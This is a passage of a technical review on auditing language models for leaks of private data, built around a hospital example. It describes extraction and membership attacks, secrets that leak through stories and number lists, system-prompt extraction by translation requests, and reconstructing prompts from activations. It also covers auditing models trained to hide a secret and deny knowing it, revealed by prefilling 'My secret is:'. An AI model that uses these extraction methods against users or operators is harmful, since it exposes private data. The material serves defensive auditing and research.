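where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is 93.75% if one prompt leaks and about 27% if twenty do. Over the 30 leaking pairs, the auditor would miss every leak for an expected 41.06%, or about 12 pairs. Most of those would be among the 13 pairs with few leaking prompts. To have a 95% chance of catching a pair with a single leaking prompt, the auditor would have to check 3,892 prompts, which is 95% of the domain.

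The 41% figure depends on how many prompts leak for each secret, so it is not a general miss rate. It also comes from artificial secrets in two models, with one training seed. But it shows that a test can come back clean even when the auditor's own list contains a prompt that leaks. After 256 clean prompts, the 95% upper bound would still allow as many as 46 leaking prompts in the list.

Choosing prompts more cleverly didn't solve this. One strategy favoured prompts that shared parts with those that had already leaked. After 256 prompts, it had typically found 27.55% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random selection. Yet it typically missed all the leaks for 43.33% of the pairs, which is no improvement on random selection. It had no leaks to guide its choices until it found a pair's first one, and that first leak was enough to detect the pair.

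Feng and Stiller also tried a search that wrote new prompts and favoured those whose replies came closest to the secret. On a larger group of models, the search failed to recover an average of 82.21% of the secrets after 16 queries per secret, and 51.13% after 256. They could compare it with the complete check on 30 pairs. The search failed to recover the secret in 15 of them, but ten of those 15 leaked on at least one of the 4,096 prompts in the complete check. The search also recovered one secret that had not leaked in the complete check when each prompt was run separately. That result still held for those 4,096 prompts run separately, but the search had used different prompts and processed them in batches.

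This was also the pair whose verdict changed with batching. When the researchers ran the 4,096 prompts in groups of eight, one prompt produced the secret, and when they ran each prompt separately, none did. Over all 48 pairs, almost the same number of prompts leaked in batches (2,489) as separately (2,485). But of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in either run, 342 leaked in only one. A second run with separate prompts reproduced every output exactly, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The batched and separate runs also used different code, so batch size may not be the only cause. The hospital should therefore test its model with the software and settings it uses on the wards, where requests from several users may share a batch.

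### Audits that give opposite verdicts

Even a much larger sample helps little if the audit measures the wrong thing. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, planted known leaks in versions of the open models Pythia and Qwen2.5, with about 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. They compared four kinds of audit that a practitioner could run:

- extraction from the start of a record
- standard membership inference tests
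- LiRA, a stronger membership test that also trains reference models for comparison
- a check designed for unlearning, which tests whether the model still produces the text

Each of the four missed at least one planted leak. For some models, a single prompt recovered the secret verbatim, although standard audits reported no leak. In another experiment, membership tests detected that the model had memorized a secret, but attempts to extract it almost always failed. An auditor who ran only one kind of test could therefore have passed a model that another auditor would have failed.

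For secrets of one or two tokens, the best standard membership test detected between 8% and 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%, whereas the right prompt recovered them all. LiRA, however, separated these secrets perfectly from comparison texts. The leak it missed was in the software that served the model, not in the weights.

The audits give different results because they measure different parts of the model's behaviour. A standard membership test uses only the model's predictions on the record's own text, so it can miss an unrelated prompt that makes the model output the secret. An extraction test can miss memorized text if none of the tester's prompts make the model output it. Che and colleagues prove that, for the commonly used scores, a low result on one measure does not guarantee a low result on the other.

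These were deliberate constructions, and the most deceptive ones require control of the training or the serving software. They therefore don't show how often an honest hospital's audit would fail. They are more worrying for a regulator, who cannot assume that every operator wants the audit to find a leak. Running several kinds of test would help, but they could all still miss a leak.

### Estimating leaks too rare to observe

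A defender of testing could reply that the 3/n bound leaves out useful information because it counts every clean reply as zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample of all zeros cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. But the model also provides the probability of each token, so a tester can often measure how close a prompt came to causing a leak and extrapolate from those measurements.

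Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. For each test prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful output and converted it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. If the distribution's tail has a certain shape, as the researchers assumed, the highest score to expect among n prompts grows linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

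That is impressive for such small samples, and a hospital could use the method to learn of a leak before any patient's data appeared in a reply. However, the method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test it on attackers who adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among unseen prompts well, but they had split one collection of reworded requests at random, so the unseen prompts resembled the test prompts by design. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. Starting from 10,000 test prompts, that would cover only one day of a service that handles ten million prompts a day.

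Other methods estimate the leak probability of one fixed prompt. For a single known string, such as a phone number after a given prefix, the hospital can multiply the token probabilities, as in probabilistic extraction. A diagnosis can appear in too many different wordings for that, so the tester has to sample replies. Importance sampling reduces the number needed. The tester alters the model so that it leaks more often, samples from the altered model, and gives each leaking reply y the weight

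P(y under the original model) / P(y under the altered model)

Clean replies count as zero, and the average over all replies estimates the original model's leak probability. Suppose 50 of 500 replies leak, and each of the 50 was 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Each leak then counts as 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would produce about one such leak per 10,000 replies on average.

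Angell and colleagues altered the activations of open models and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Yang and colleagues altered the weights instead, and estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on GPT-2 Small, they used 128 replies per estimate for events rarer than one in ten million. On average, 95% of repeated estimates for an event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. These events were defined simply enough for a program to check. A hospital would need a judge to identify disclosures in ordinary prose, and the judge's mistakes would affect the estimate.

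Importance sampling can also fail without visible signs. Suppose the original model sometimes reveals a diagnosis through an unusual phrase that the altered model almost never uses. A set of samples from the altered model would usually contain no example of that leak, so the estimate would be too low. The method also needs access to the weights.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare output on random prompts. It tested them on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens that the models ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. The estimates were checked against reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Methods that searched for inputs that produce the token often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which a hospital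 could mistake for proof that the event never happens. Another method avoided zeros by recombining parts of the activations as if they were independent, but it overestimated the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, though its errors varied more between tokens. They suggest that an auditor who most fears missing a failure may prefer the method that overestimates.

If the ward software fills in a fixed form, such an estimate could help the hospital decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With a free-text box, the hospital would still need to find the prompt most likely to cause a leak, and the reworded requests show that a small change of wording can make a leak several orders of magnitude more likely.

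## Can a secret leak through text that never states it?

The hospital's model can also disclose data that it receives during use. When a doctor asks for a letter to a patient's employer confirming a month's absence, the software may put the whole patient record in the context, with an instruction not to mention the diagnosis. The model computes every token from the whole context, so the diagnosis can still affect which details the letter includes, its length and its wording. If those features vary with the diagnosis, a reader can learn something about it from them, even if a search of the letter for the name of the disease finds nothing.

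### Leakage as a better guess

Researchers who study information flow in software measure leakage by what an observer gains. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) defines it by comparing how vulnerable a secret is before and after the observer sees the output. A common measure of vulnerability is the chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a secret X and an output Y, *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) writes this as

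V(X) = max over x of P(X = x)

V(X | Y) = sum over y of P(Y = y) × max over x of P(X = x | Y = y)

and the leakage in bits is

log₂ [ V(X | Y) / V(X) ]

Suppose a patient has one of 16 equally likely diagnoses, so an observer's best guess is right with probability 1/16. A report does not name the diagnosis, but it mentions which of four clinics will see the patient, and each clinic treats a different four of the 16 conditions. The best guess is now right with probability 1/4. That is four times the original probability, so the report has leaked log₂(4) = 2 bits of the 4 bits that naming the diagnosis would leak.

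An older measure uses Shannon entropy, which averages the observer's uncertainty. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes Smith's objection that this does not suit an attacker who has only one try. A second report might name the diagnosis one time in four and otherwise reveal nothing. By Shannon's measure, it would leak 1 bit, half as much as the report that mentions the clinic. Yet the observer's guess would now be right about 30% of the time (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/16), a leak of 2.25 bits by the one-guess measure.

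Neither measure accounts for how much harm a leak does. If 1% of patients have HIV, an observer who always guesses "no" is already right 99% of the time, so letters that reveal every patient's status leak less than 0.02 bits by the one-guess measure. *An Algebraic Approach* assigns a value to each guess, so correctly identifying a patient with HIV can count for much more than correctly ruling it out.

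### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether language models leak a secret through text that never states it. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and was asked to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because some models tended to pick whichever story came first. In a separate test, the second copy had up to 20 tries to name the word without being given a list of candidates.

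The secret word never appeared in a story, but the guesses were often right:

| Model | Right story chosen, writer told not to reveal the word | Right story chosen, writer told to avoid all associations | Word named, writer told not to reveal it (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
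| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

For Llama 4, the improvement from 50% to 79.3% is a leak of about 0.67 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for a choice between two stories. The secret mostly affected the theme. When the secret word was "violin", one story described a stringed instrument and a bow.

A score reliably below 50% is also a leak, because an observer who knows the pattern can reverse the answer. This matters most when the writer was told to avoid every theme and image linked to the word. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. GPT-5.4, as the reader, chose the right story only 8.8% of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right 91.2% of the time. But the reader found it much harder to name the word without a list of candidates, and successes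 fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2. The stronger instruction therefore helps against a reader with no idea what the secret is, but much less against an employer who already suspects a particular illness.

Without any request for secrecy, Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet leaked almost every time. The milder instruction, which told them not to reveal the word, helped these three models, lowering the score by 20 to 27 percentage points, but made no difference to Opus.

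Leakage fell to chance when models wrote a short joke. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, which left a reader nothing to compare. Five-paragraph essays were also near chance for every model except Llama 4, although they were almost as long as the stories. A fixed structure seems to limit how much the secret can affect the text, so a standard form may be safer than a free-form letter. Holtzman and West tested only single words and creative writing, and all their readers were models. In two model families, the smallest versions leaked little or nothing while larger ones scored 83% to 84%, so there is no reason to expect better models to stop leaking.

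### Secret numbers in harmless replies

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it. In 160 direct requests, no model disclosed the number. The researchers then set harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length, and for each model they attacked, they trained a separate small language model to infer the secret from the replies. An attacker could train such a model by putting invented secrets in a public model's context and recording how its replies change.

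The best attack recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Opus, or about 13.0 of the 13.3 bits in a four-digit secret, and 44% from Gemini. These results come from the most revealing prompts and the best reader for each model, so an ordinary reply would leak less. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never leaked above chance with secrets of four digits or more.

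The likely cause is that a model told to keep the number 47 secret tends not to write it at all. If a model chose two-digit numbers evenly, the chance that a given number would be missing from a list of 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a number that never appears would almost certainly be the secret. Real models choose numbers unevenly, so the attacker first has to learn how often each model normally writes each number. When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of the same length in the context, they could recover only the protected one. For Opus, replacing a short secrecy instruction with a long, emphatic policy raised the share of digits recovered from 5.4%, which is below chance, to 64.3%.

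Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found the opposite effect with the open model Qwen3-8B. When they warned the model of an audit for leaks, the share of single replies from which the secret could be identified fell from 79.2% to 44.0%. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The hospital could not assume that its own model would show either effect.

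Their attack needs the model's weights, but no trained reader. The attacker inserts each candidate secret s into a copy of the prompt, c(s), and calculates how probable the observed replies would have been:

score(s) = sum over replies of [ average over tokens of log P(token | c(s), earlier tokens) ]

The researchers took the candidate with the highest score as their best guess. The secrets were four-digit PINs, and the replies were lists of ten random even numbers. They discarded every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists, they ranked the correct PIN first among 10,000 candidates in 24 of 50 cases and in the top five in 36. In smaller trials, they recovered one of six PINs from a second model and none of six from a third. Accuracy fell to chance when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10,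 because the lists were then nearly identical whatever the secret was.

Scoring the replies with a different model worked much less well, so the hospital has another reason to protect its fine-tuned weights. It is unclear whether the public version of its model would be similar enough to the fine-tuned one for an attacker to use instead.

A secret seems to leak most when the task has the model make similar kinds of choices. Secret words affected stories and secret numbers affected lists of numbers, but open-ended writing revealed almost nothing about the numbers. A third test is closer to the case of patient data. Fairoze and colleagues gave Opus random subsets of 15 facts about one user, such as a health condition, and set it routine writing tasks. Their classifier then predicted which facts had been in the context. For a fact equally likely to be present or absent, its results imply it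 would be right about 66% of the time, compared with 53% for a judge that looked for the fact in the text. The gain is modest and comes from a single profile, but existing privacy benchmarks rely on judges that look for the fact in the text.

All these results are lower bounds, since a better attack might recover more. For secrets from a finite list, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) tracks exactly what an ideal observer would believe after each token, so it can estimate the leakage itself rather than only a lower bound. It also adds randomness to keep the leakage below a proved limit. The demonstration used only GPT-2 Small. Proving zero leakage on every prompt, which is called non-interference, would be even harder.

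### Models that disclose the secret outright

Simpler attacks work on many models. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models from an online catalogue. They put a 16-character code in each model's system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and told the model never to reveal the code. An AI agent steered by a researcher then extracted the code from 296 of the models. For 116 of those, it only had to ask for a French translation of the instructions.

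Another 17 models were unusable for the test, and 50 did not disclose the code, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers stress that this shows only that their attempts failed. They counted only exact copies of the code. One of the 50 was a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model from which Fairoze and colleagues recovered every two-digit secret. The code was meaningless, so the results may not apply to a diagnosis, which a model might be less likely to disclose.

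### Private details in written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators often treat this text as internal. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models the profile of an invented user and asked them whether to share one item, such as the user's age, in a situation such as booking a restaurant. The researchers instructed the models to use placeholders for personal data in their reasoning. Eight reasoning models still repeated private details in their reasoning in 19% to 78% of cases, and none used placeholders in more than about 5%.

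On average, 5.55% of answers included some of the reasoning by accident. An attacker can also ask for the reasoning, and in 24.7% of cases, adding an instruction to repeat it produced private details that a similar attack on the system prompt had not. When the researchers made three of the models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the answers revealed less private data, but the reasoning contained it more often. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites later studies that also found more leakage with longer reasoning. The effect on answers is less consistent, since *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) found that step-by-step reasoning worsened leaks in final answers on most tasks.

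Replacing private details with placeholders before the model wrote its answer raised the average privacy score by 3.13 percentage points but lowered the usefulness score by 8.13. The models seem to need some of those details to do the task.

If the hospital stores the reasoning, its logs will contain details that the model correctly left out of the letter. The logs need the same access limits and deletion dates as the patient records. Deleting the reasoning immediately would be safer, but staff could not use it to investigate a mistake.

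### Prompts recovered from activations

Stored activations carry a similar risk. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts produce different activations. The operations in a standard transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so the squared distance between two prompts' final activations is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the activations differ. Randomly chosen weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same final activations, and the paper proves that ordinary training steps do not change this.

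In practice, the recovery algorithm, SipIt, reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on ten-token prompts to two models with seven and eight billion parameters, even after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly with a slower method. They also showed that an attacker can detect a failed reconstruction without the original text, because one wrong token makes the computed activations differ sharply from the stored ones.

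A patient record is much longer than these prompts. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, but the hardest prompt pairs became harder to tell apart as prompts grew longer and activations were rounded more coarsely. An attacker may therefore fail to recover a whole record exactly, but needs only the line with the diagnosis. Logs of output probabilities call for similar caution because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to them, at least in exact arithmetic.

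Adding random noise to activations before storing them is a poor defence. Bell tested 1,536 kinds of noise on activations from a single layer. None left the activations both moderately useful and moderately private against an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed. With one kind of noise, a simple attacker found the right prompt only 7% of the time, but an attacker who adapted to the noise found it every time.

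Scrambling the data with a secret key is more promising. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) report in *Shadow in the Cache* that servers usually keep the key-value cache unencrypted because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow replies too much. Their method scrambles the cache with secret, reversible matrices. It defeated the attacks they tried, mostly with less than 1% added delay and almost no loss of accuracy. Anyone who has the matrices can undo the scrambling, so the hospital would have to store them separately from the cache. It should also delete any saved activations when it deletes the record.

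### When a disclosure is wrong

Whether the hospital should have sent a letter depends on more than the number of bits it leaks. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on whose information it is, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the person shared it. In an example from Green and colleagues, an assistant may share a medication history with a healthcare provider but not with a travel website.

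A patient expects her hospital to include the sentence "She takes antiretroviral medication and has a blood test every three months" in a referral to a new doctor, and leaving it out could be dangerous. Putting the same sentence in a letter to her employer would break the terms on which she told the hospital, and she could lose her job. If neither the doctor nor the employer knew her diagnosis, both learn the same amount from the sentence.

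The definition of a leak therefore has to include the recipient and the purpose, which models often misjudge. Green and colleagues examined 100 answers that had leaked private data. The most common cause, in about 40% of them, was that the model misunderstood the task or its norms. In another 11%, the model shared the data simply because someone had asked for it.

The hospital can avoid relying on the model's judgement by giving it only what the employer's letter needs, which is the patient's name and the dates of absence. Removing just the word "HIV" from the record would not be enough, because the medication list would still reveal the diagnosis.

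## What can be read from a model's weights and activations?

The hospital has its model's weights and can record the activations for any letter it runs through the model, so it could look for patient data inside the model instead of waiting for a prompt that brings the data out. The methods for doing this come from interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and activations produce its behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide them into those that only observe a network and those that change part of it to see what happens. An audit may need both, because activations can contain information that never affects a reply.

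### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether activations differ between letters that were in the training data and letters that were not. It runs both kinds through the model, records the activation h at one layer, and fits a list of numbers w and a constant b so that

probability that the letter was in the training data = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

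The hospital then tests the probe on letters it did not use for fitting. This requires examples with known answers, so a probe can detect only what an auditor has already thought to look for.

In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained membership probes at every layer of two open models. On WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a benchmark that separates training texts from other texts by date, the probes for Qwen2-7B reached a peak AUROC of 0.78 near layer 20. An earlier study that they cite scored 0.51 on the same benchmark with a test based on the model's output probabilities. Dai and colleagues trusted a probe only if it beat a classifier given only the text, and if probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. But the two groups of texts differ in age, so some of the 0.78 could come from signs of age in the model's activations that simple word statistics miss.

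The signal was much weaker for Tulu 3, whose later training data is public. The probes scored 0.553 on the Aya collection and 0.605 on WildChat. In a small test on mathematics problems, probes on a fine-tuned model scored between 0.30 and 0.55 depending on the layer, while the model's ordinary prediction error scored 0.61. White-box access therefore doesn't always make a membership test stronger.

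### Stored, or only easier to read out?

A membership score can rise because training stored more of a text, or because training made the model more likely to express what it already stored. Dai and colleagues measured the two separately. For each layer ℓ, they compared how well three predictors guessed the next token of a text, where the loss L is −log of the probability given to the correct token:

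D(ℓ) = average of [ L(token frequencies alone) − L(probe on layer ℓ) ]

U(ℓ) = average of [ L(token frequencies alone) − L(logit lens on layer ℓ) ]

The logit lens applies the model's own final step, the matrix W and softmax, to an earlier layer as if it were the last one. D estimates how much of a text a simple decoder could recover from a layer, and U estimates how much of it the model itself would output from that layer. To isolate the effect of training-set membership, the researchers took the change in each score for texts in the training set and subtracted the change for similar texts outside it.

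Ordinary fine-tuning raised both D and U for the training texts relative to the others, and the effect grew with repeated passes through the data. Another attack trains the model further by rewarding it for reconstructing candidate texts. It lowered U overall, but by less for texts that had been in the training data. At the last layer, this difference was 0.18 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 0.20 on a set of olympiad problems. A difference of 0.20 corresponds to a probability about 22% higher per token. D hardly differed between the groups, so the attack mainly changed how the model read out information it already had. Each draw contained only 32 or 64 problems.

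The distinction affects what the hospital should do. If a monthly update raises D for last month's letters, the update has stored more of them, and the hospital should reconsider what it trains on. If only U rises, the letters may have been in the weights for some time, and reverting to the previous version may not remove them.

Dai and colleagues also found that membership tests can fail even when training has changed a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen2-7B on 640 mathematics prompts, 64 of them from a benchmark, and rewarded it for correct final answers without using the written solutions. A test based on the model's loss on those solutions then scored 0.494, which is chance level. By comparison, two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions gave a score of 0.908. After the reward-based training, the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 benchmark problems and fell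 from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 held-out problems. The gap between the two sets is statistically uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points). Still, if the hospital trained its model by scoring drafts instead of showing it finished letters, a membership test that didn't detect those letters would be weak evidence that training on them had left the model unchanged.

### Testing cause by patching

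A probe can find information in a model's activations but cannot establish that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model does by replacing activations during a run. A researcher might run a model on two letters that differ only in the diagnosis, copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and let the model finish. If the reply now fits the first diagnosis, the copied activations were enough to cause the change.

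Dai and colleagues gave the same text to the original model and to the one trained by the reconstruction attack, then swapped the models' activations at one layer in both directions (activation patching). On the olympiad problems, the difference between training texts and other texts formed between layers 8 and 20. On the AIME problems, it also formed after layer 8, but the estimate for layer 20 was too noisy to interpret. This locates a step in the computation but does not identify the weights that store a text.

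### Where memorized text is

Dai and colleagues cite work that identified internal representations involved when a model starts and continues reciting a memorized passage, and work that changed a model's behaviour by altering those representations. These findings do not give the hospital a list of the people whose letters are in the model.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates memorized material from general ability across all the weights. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized text, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change in the weights stops the model from reciting the text. But those directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction affects only one text in 1,000, with a curvature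 of 100 for that text, while another affects all 1,000 with a curvature of 1. The average curvature is 0.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. Directions used for memorization therefore look flat on average, while those used for general ability stay moderately curved.

An auditor could use this method to separate weight directions that are used for many texts from those that are used for few. However, the average no longer contains any link to a particular patient, and the method places abilities on a continuum between memorization and reasoning, with no sharp boundary.

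### A score for every record during training

The hospital runs its own fine-tuning, so it can also take measurements while the weights are changing. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for each record at each training step. The gradient g of a record is the list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that record changes with each weight. The score is

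GNQ = gᵀ S⁻¹ g

where S is the sum of g gᵀ over the other records in the batch, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The score is high when a record pulls the weights in a direction that few others do. Take a model with only two weights, and let S have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A record with gradient (3, 0) scores 9/100 = 0.09, while one with gradient (0, 3) scores 9/1 = 9. Both pull equally hard, but the first is lost among similar records and the second stands out.

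The researchers connect the score to how much information the final weights contain about whether a record was in the training set. The training data influences the weights only through the gradients at each step, so the final weights contain at most the sum of the information in those gradients. If the gradients follow a normal distribution, that sum has an upper limit that rises with the record's total score. Treating the gradients as normal is an approximation, as is using one batch to represent all the data, and the derivation covers only the simplest form of gradient descent. The hospital could use the score to rank its letters by risk, but should not present it as a guarantee.

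The score ranked sentences well in a small experiment. Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 invented claims, such as one about a squirrel that lives on moonlight, then tried to extract each sentence from its first 12 tokens. They recovered all of the 20 highest-scoring sentences and 35 of the top 40. They recovered only 7 of the top 20 ranked by an older measure, which compares models trained with and without a sentence, and 5 and 9 from two random selections of 20. Scoring made each training step about 12% longer.

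In a second experiment, on news articles, the scores matched extraction less closely. Extraction succeeded for 70% of the group with the highest scores but for nearly 90% of the group just below it. The researchers argue that the score measures information in the weights, which a weak attack may fail to recover. A common phrase can also be easy to extract despite a low score, because the model would have produced it anyway. The hospital could use the ranking to decide which letters to test most thoroughly or leave out of the next update, but nobody has shown that the ranking works as well on a model of nine billion parameters.

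### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and gradient scores start from a known record or a known question. A sparse autoencoder can suggest things that the auditor has not thought of. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a long list of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … with almost all of the amounts a equal to zero

Training a sparse autoencoder penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the method assumes superposition, the overlap between features that makes single neurons hard to interpret. After training, a person or another language model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

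Many features are active on almost any text, so an auditor needs a way to choose. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them by

score = average activation on the chosen tokens × log(1 / share of all text on which the feature is active)

A feature with an average activation of 2 scores 13.8 if it is active on one token in 1,000, but only 1.4 if it is active on half of all tokens. The method favours rare features, and a rare diagnosis might produce one.

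The features found by a sparse autoencoder are not a fixed inventory of the information in a model. The failures Barez and colleagues describe include features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. If an auditor finds no feature for a patient's illness, the autoencoder may not have learned one.

### Activations translated into sentences

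Since at least 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words, at first for narrow tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made copies of a model that accept its activations as input and answer questions about them. They insert an activation v from the model under study into the oracle at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own early activation is h, by computing

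h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the insertion always has the same relative strength. The oracle then answers a question in ordinary language, such as what the text's author feels. It learned from about a million training examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a given activation.

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to write a description z of an activation h, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

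‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

so a description earns a reward for containing whatever helps the rebuilding. The pairs in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions included traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the context.

The descriptions' main weakness is that they contain false statements. For instance, when a text mentioned a dynasty, a description might name a king the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Longer training does not solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims did not fall during training, and Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that descriptions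 became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also gained more unsupported details. Oracles have a similar fault, as they often give answers with little basis.

That is a serious problem for patient data. If a description says that Mrs Smith has HIV, the theme of illness may be right but the diagnosis invented. The hospital would have to confirm the claim by other means and protect the description itself as a sensitive document.

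Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in descriptions of activations by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Applying this throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also tested whether descriptions contain information that a model cannot report. Given a text, Qwen3-8B had to name the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may shrink as models improve.

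### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers test whether such tools find hidden knowledge by training a secret into a model and asking an auditor to discover it. Cywiński and colleagues made three kinds of model. The first gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The second obeyed coded instructions in its prompt and would not reveal them. Models of the third kind were trained to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, and denied knowing the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that saw a prompt and a reply, with or without a tool's output.

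On ordinary prompts, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders raised the auditor's success in most settings. They did not help when applied to the original model, before it learned the secret, except that the original model could already decode some of the instructions. This comparison is good evidence that the tools were detecting the secret itself.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, though, a simpler method did better. The researchers began the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let the model continue. This revealed the coded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time, without access to activations. The internal tools helped less, probably because a model can refuse a question without activating the secret. An auditor should therefore record activations while the model is doing a task that needs the information. For the hospital, that means recording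 while the model drafts a patient's letter rather than while it refuses to discuss the patient.

The secret word was the hardest to get from direct questions. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. In a test closer to patient records, they fine-tuned models on 500 texts about each of 100 invented people, gave each model only a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. But when asked directly, the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. An oracle is therefore a poor substitute for direct questions and is most useful when a model refuses to answer them.

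Planted secrets may also be easier to find than real ones. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models on little besides the secret, and its traces in the activations made the internal tools look unrealistically good. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

### Searching for planted behaviour

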